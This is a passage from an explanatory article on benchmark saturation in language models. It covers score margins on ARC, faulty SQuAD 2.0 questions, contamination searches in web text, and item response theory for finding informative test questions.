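GPT-3 scored 51.5% on ARC in 2020 without being trained on it, well below Aristo. Specialised systems still led in January 2021, when the public ranking had 35 entries. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues report a top Challenge score of 81.1% at that time, which their own model raised by 0.3 points. GPT-4 later beat all of these scores, though it was not designed for science exams.

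Methods designed for MCTest raised scores on it by about eight points in three years, and pretrained language models added another 24 points in the next three years. Scores reached their ceiling mostly because of progress in training on general text, which had little to do with any of the four tests.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better model

A test is saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates good models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be too close to tell apart statistically, and they must be approaching the highest level the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the test stagnant, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead. LiveBench, a collection of regularly updated questions, was stagnant, with its top five models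 about one point apart at around 79%. The definition leaves out human performance because human scores are often missing or unreliable, and models that outscore humans may still differ from one another.

ARC shows how little a small difference means near the ceiling. The Challenge test set has 1,172 questions, so for a model that answers 96% of them correctly, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,172) = 0.011

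or 1.1 points either way. In July 2024, Meta listed Llama 3.1 405B at 96.9%, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.7% each, and GPT-4 at 96.4%. The whole range is half a point, or about six questions.

That margin is for a single score. Two models that take the same test can be compared more precisely by looking only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 24 of these. If the models were equally good, each would get about 12 right. To show a real difference, one would need a lead of more than 1.96 × √24, or 9.6 questions, which means getting at least 17 right to the other's 7. Even then, the lead would be less than a point, and a different prompt or stricter answer extraction could change it.

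Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 language tests, including SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA. They took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divided it by the standard error of that gap, and calculated

index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the gap is zero and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

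The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions, n, with its square root. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, therefore counts as having about 22. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, or "very high". With all 500 problems in the formula, the index would be 0.14, or "low", although a one-point gap could still be due to chance. When the researchers tried using n itself, the order of the 60 tests stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

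Akhtar and colleagues also examined what keeps a test from becoming saturated. Of the tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower indexes, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Tests with free answers did no better than those with a fixed set of answers. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help either. Only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to be sure, but SQuAD's test set was also private, and systems still passed the human score in little more than two years.

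Saturation is not a fault if the models have mastered the task. Whether they have depends on how much of the rise in scores came from better models, how many of the remaining errors are mistakes in the test, and how many of the questions the models had already seen.

### Are the last errors the models' or the test's?

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined the common assumption that the last few errors models make on an old test are just mistakes in its answer key. They gave a range of current models samples from 15 such tests, including 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0, and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answers in the keys, removed badly written questions and kept the rest.

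They removed 86 of the 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions, or 34%, and corrected the answer keys of four others, so faulty questions were a bigger problem than wrong answers in the key. Some of the removed questions were so open that nobody could list all the acceptable answers, such as one about what the Edict of Nantes did for the Huguenots in France. Others came from the workers who wrote unanswerable questions in 2018. One reads, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because someone had replaced "is" with "isn't" in an existing question.

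The effect on the scores was large:

| SQuAD 2.0 sample | Questions | Average errors per model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 56.2 | 22% |
| After the review | 164 | 9.9 | 6% |

By this count, faulty questions caused 82% of the models' errors. Differences in wording explain little of this, because the researchers also used GPT-4o to accept equivalent answers when scoring the original questions. But they considered removing only questions that at least one model had missed, and deciding whether a question is too vague takes judgement. They may have discarded some that were difficult but fair, which would make the models look better than they are.

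Even so, no model got all 164 remaining questions right. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, with three errors each, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, made 35. In one example, the passage says that builders must have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, to avoid damaging them. The question asks what digging a foundation protects from damage. The right response is to abstain, because digging could cause damage rather than prevent it. Twenty of the 24 models answered with utility lines or a list of them.

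This looks like the overstability that Jia and Liang found in 2017, since the models accepted a question that used the passage's words but changed the relation between them. The models may also have guessed what a clumsy question was supposed to mean, as many people would. Vendrow and colleagues had kept the question as a fair one, which shows how hard it is to tell fair questions from flawed ones.

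Grading errors can also limit scores. When Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues removed ARC's answer options, online workers rated the best model's answers at 81%. The researchers' preliminary tests suggested that perfect answers might score only about 90%, because some of the workers' ratings were unreliable. About half of the gap between 81% and 100% may therefore have come from unreliable grading.

### Copies of the questions on the web

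The other suspicion about high scores is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so researchers usually search large public collections of web text instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of such text and looked for the questions of 24 tests. For each question, they did the following:

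1. Take a stretch of 50 characters starting at each word, as far as the length of the question allows.
2. Search for each stretch in the collection.
3. Calculate the share of stretches that occur at least once.
4. Call the question "dirty" if the share is 80% or more, "suspicious" if it is from 20% to 80%, and "clean" if it is lower.

They tested up to 1,000 items from each dataset. The table gives the share that were dirty in each of four collections. The Pile and DCLM-baseline were made for training language models, and the other two are general web crawls from early 2025.

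| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| ARC, Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| SQuAD, passages | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A third of the ARC questions is a large share, and across all 24 tests, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared together with the correct answer in the same form as in the test. But the rates vary widely between collections. SQuAD's rate was 12 times as high in one crawl as in the other, so a figure from one collection is a poor guide to a model trained on another.

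The SQuAD figures also measure something different, because for tests with a passage, Xu and colleagues searched the web for the passage rather than the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so matches are to be expected. A model trained on the article may have an advantage, but its training data did not necessarily include the questions or the workers' answers.

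The method misses a lot because it requires exact matches, including capital letters. In a question of 20 average-length words, changing one word near the middle breaks about nine of the 12 stretches. With only a quarter intact, the question drops from "dirty" to "suspicious". A complete rewording, like the two TriviaQA questions about the hygrometer, would count as clean. The method can also wrongly flag short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", from another test, which appeared in a list of unrelated English sentences.

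Nor does finding a question prove that it raised a model's score. A rough calculation shows how much it could have done so. Suppose a model has memorised every one of the 32.6% of Challenge questions that are dirty in DCLM-baseline and scores 96% overall. Its accuracy on the other questions must then be

(96 − 32.6) / 67.4 = 94%

If the search had missed as many copies as it found, the figure would still be about 89%. Contamination on this scale could therefore add a few points, enough to determine how models near the ceiling rank, but it cannot explain a rise from 27% to 96%. The calculation covers only copied questions. A model may also have learned the same science from textbooks and encyclopaedias, as pupils do.

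Xu and colleagues did not include TriviaQA, whose questions came from public websites. OpenAI's check of GPT-3 on that dataset also could not detect rewordings.

### Which questions still tell systems apart?

Reading every question that some model has missed takes a lot of work. A method from educational testing, item response theory, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to find the questions worth reading. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied it to 161 systems that had answered the 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0. The fullest of their main models gives the probability that a system answers a question correctly as

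p = λ / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the system's skill and β is the question's difficulty. The discriminability, γ, is how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. The feasibility, λ, is the highest chance of success that any system can have, however skilled. A program estimates all four from the systems' answers alone, without using the text of the questions.

If two systems have skills of 2 and 3, and γ and λ are both 1, they answer a question with a difficulty of 2.5 correctly 38% and 62% of the time, so the question helps to tell them apart. Both answer a question with a difficulty of −4 correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Adding hundreds of questions that easy would raise both scores without showing which system is better.

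The researchers also use a formula for how much information a question gives about a system's skill:

information = γ² × p × (1 − p)

This assumes a feasibility of 1. The information is greatest when the system has an even chance of success. At a 96% chance, it is about 15% of that maximum, so a test gives little information when scores are near its ceiling.

The other two quantities help to find faulty questions. A negative γ means that better systems are more likely to get the question wrong, which suggests a mistake in the answer key. The most extreme case in SQuAD 2.0 is a question about why demand for rentals decreased, where the key is that demand for higher-quality housing increased. That key is not obviously wrong, so someone still has to check it against the passage. A low λ can indicate a question that nobody could answer reliably, such as "who was the first president" with Rajendra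 Prasad, India's first president, as the key. But a question that every current system fails may just be very hard, and the systems' answers alone are not always enough to tell whether it is hard or faulty.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the method by hiding 10% of the answers and using it to predict them. It predicted them better than a simpler statistical model did, even when that model could use the words of the question and passage. Rankings based on estimated skill were also somewhat more stable across different samples of questions than rankings based on accuracy. The advantage was largest for small samples, so the method is most useful to someone who can test only a few hundred questions.

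*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) used answers from 18 language models to compare 29 datasets. SNLI and MNLI no longer separated the strongest models, while HellaSwag was among the three datasets that best separated them. Questions that ask for a span, like SQuAD 2.0's, separated strong models from weak ones well. These findings describe the models of 2021, and HellaSwag has since become much easier for newer models.

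Some tests may saturate suddenly because most of their questions are about equally hard, so a model that improves enough to answer one of them can soon answer nearly all. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared collection of test results, compares datasets including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game. Wordle Arena's items are generally harder and vary more in difficulty. According to the paper, GPQA may quickly go from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena is expected to keep producing challenging cases.

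### Tests for smaller models and new methods

A test that is too easy for the strongest models can still be about the right difficulty for small ones. In Borchmann's tests with all the options shown, Llama 65B scored 70.2% on ARC's Challenge Set, Gemma 7B scored 79.0% and Yi 6B scored 80.5%. The margin of error for a score near 80% is about 2.3 points, so Yi's lead of more than ten points over the much larger Llama is not due to chance.

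Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) used ARC in this way in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, which compares a new Italian language model with 15 others, most of them small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. They chose the most popular test for each kind of task, which for reasoning was ARC-Challenge. The new model matched or beat four other Italian models on that test but did worse than gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

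The researchers gave the models three versions of the test. The models answered directly in the first version and reasoned step by step before answering in the second. The third was a machine translation of the second into Italian. Translating an existing test is much cheaper than writing a new one, but a lower score may come from the model's weaker Italian or from errors in the translation. The researchers therefore also used ITALIC, a test with a large amount of text originally written in Italian.

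In their survey of four earlier model reports, the two from 2024 (Llama 3 and DeepSeekMoE) included ARC-Challenge, but the two from 2025 (Qwen3 and gpt-oss) did not.

Developers also use the tests at intervals during training, to see whether a model is improving long before it can follow instructions or explain an answer. Borchmann notes that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options gives meaningful results even at this stage, because the model only has to choose an option, not write an answer. If each option is scored separately, the results are useful for comparing two stages of the same training run, but they can't be compared with the 96% scored by a finished model that was shown all the options together. Very small models can give unstable answers to ARC questions, so a change between two stages may be due to chance.

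Researchers trying out a method often need a test with known results more than a difficult one. The 2026 experiments with SQuAD passages and irrelevant text, and those that used TriviaQA to check whether altering a model had damaged its knowledge, compared the same model's scores under two conditions. A few errors in the answer key matter less in such a comparison, because they affect both scores. The ceiling still matters when a method is meant to improve a model, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't gain much, though its score can still fall a long way if a method damages it.
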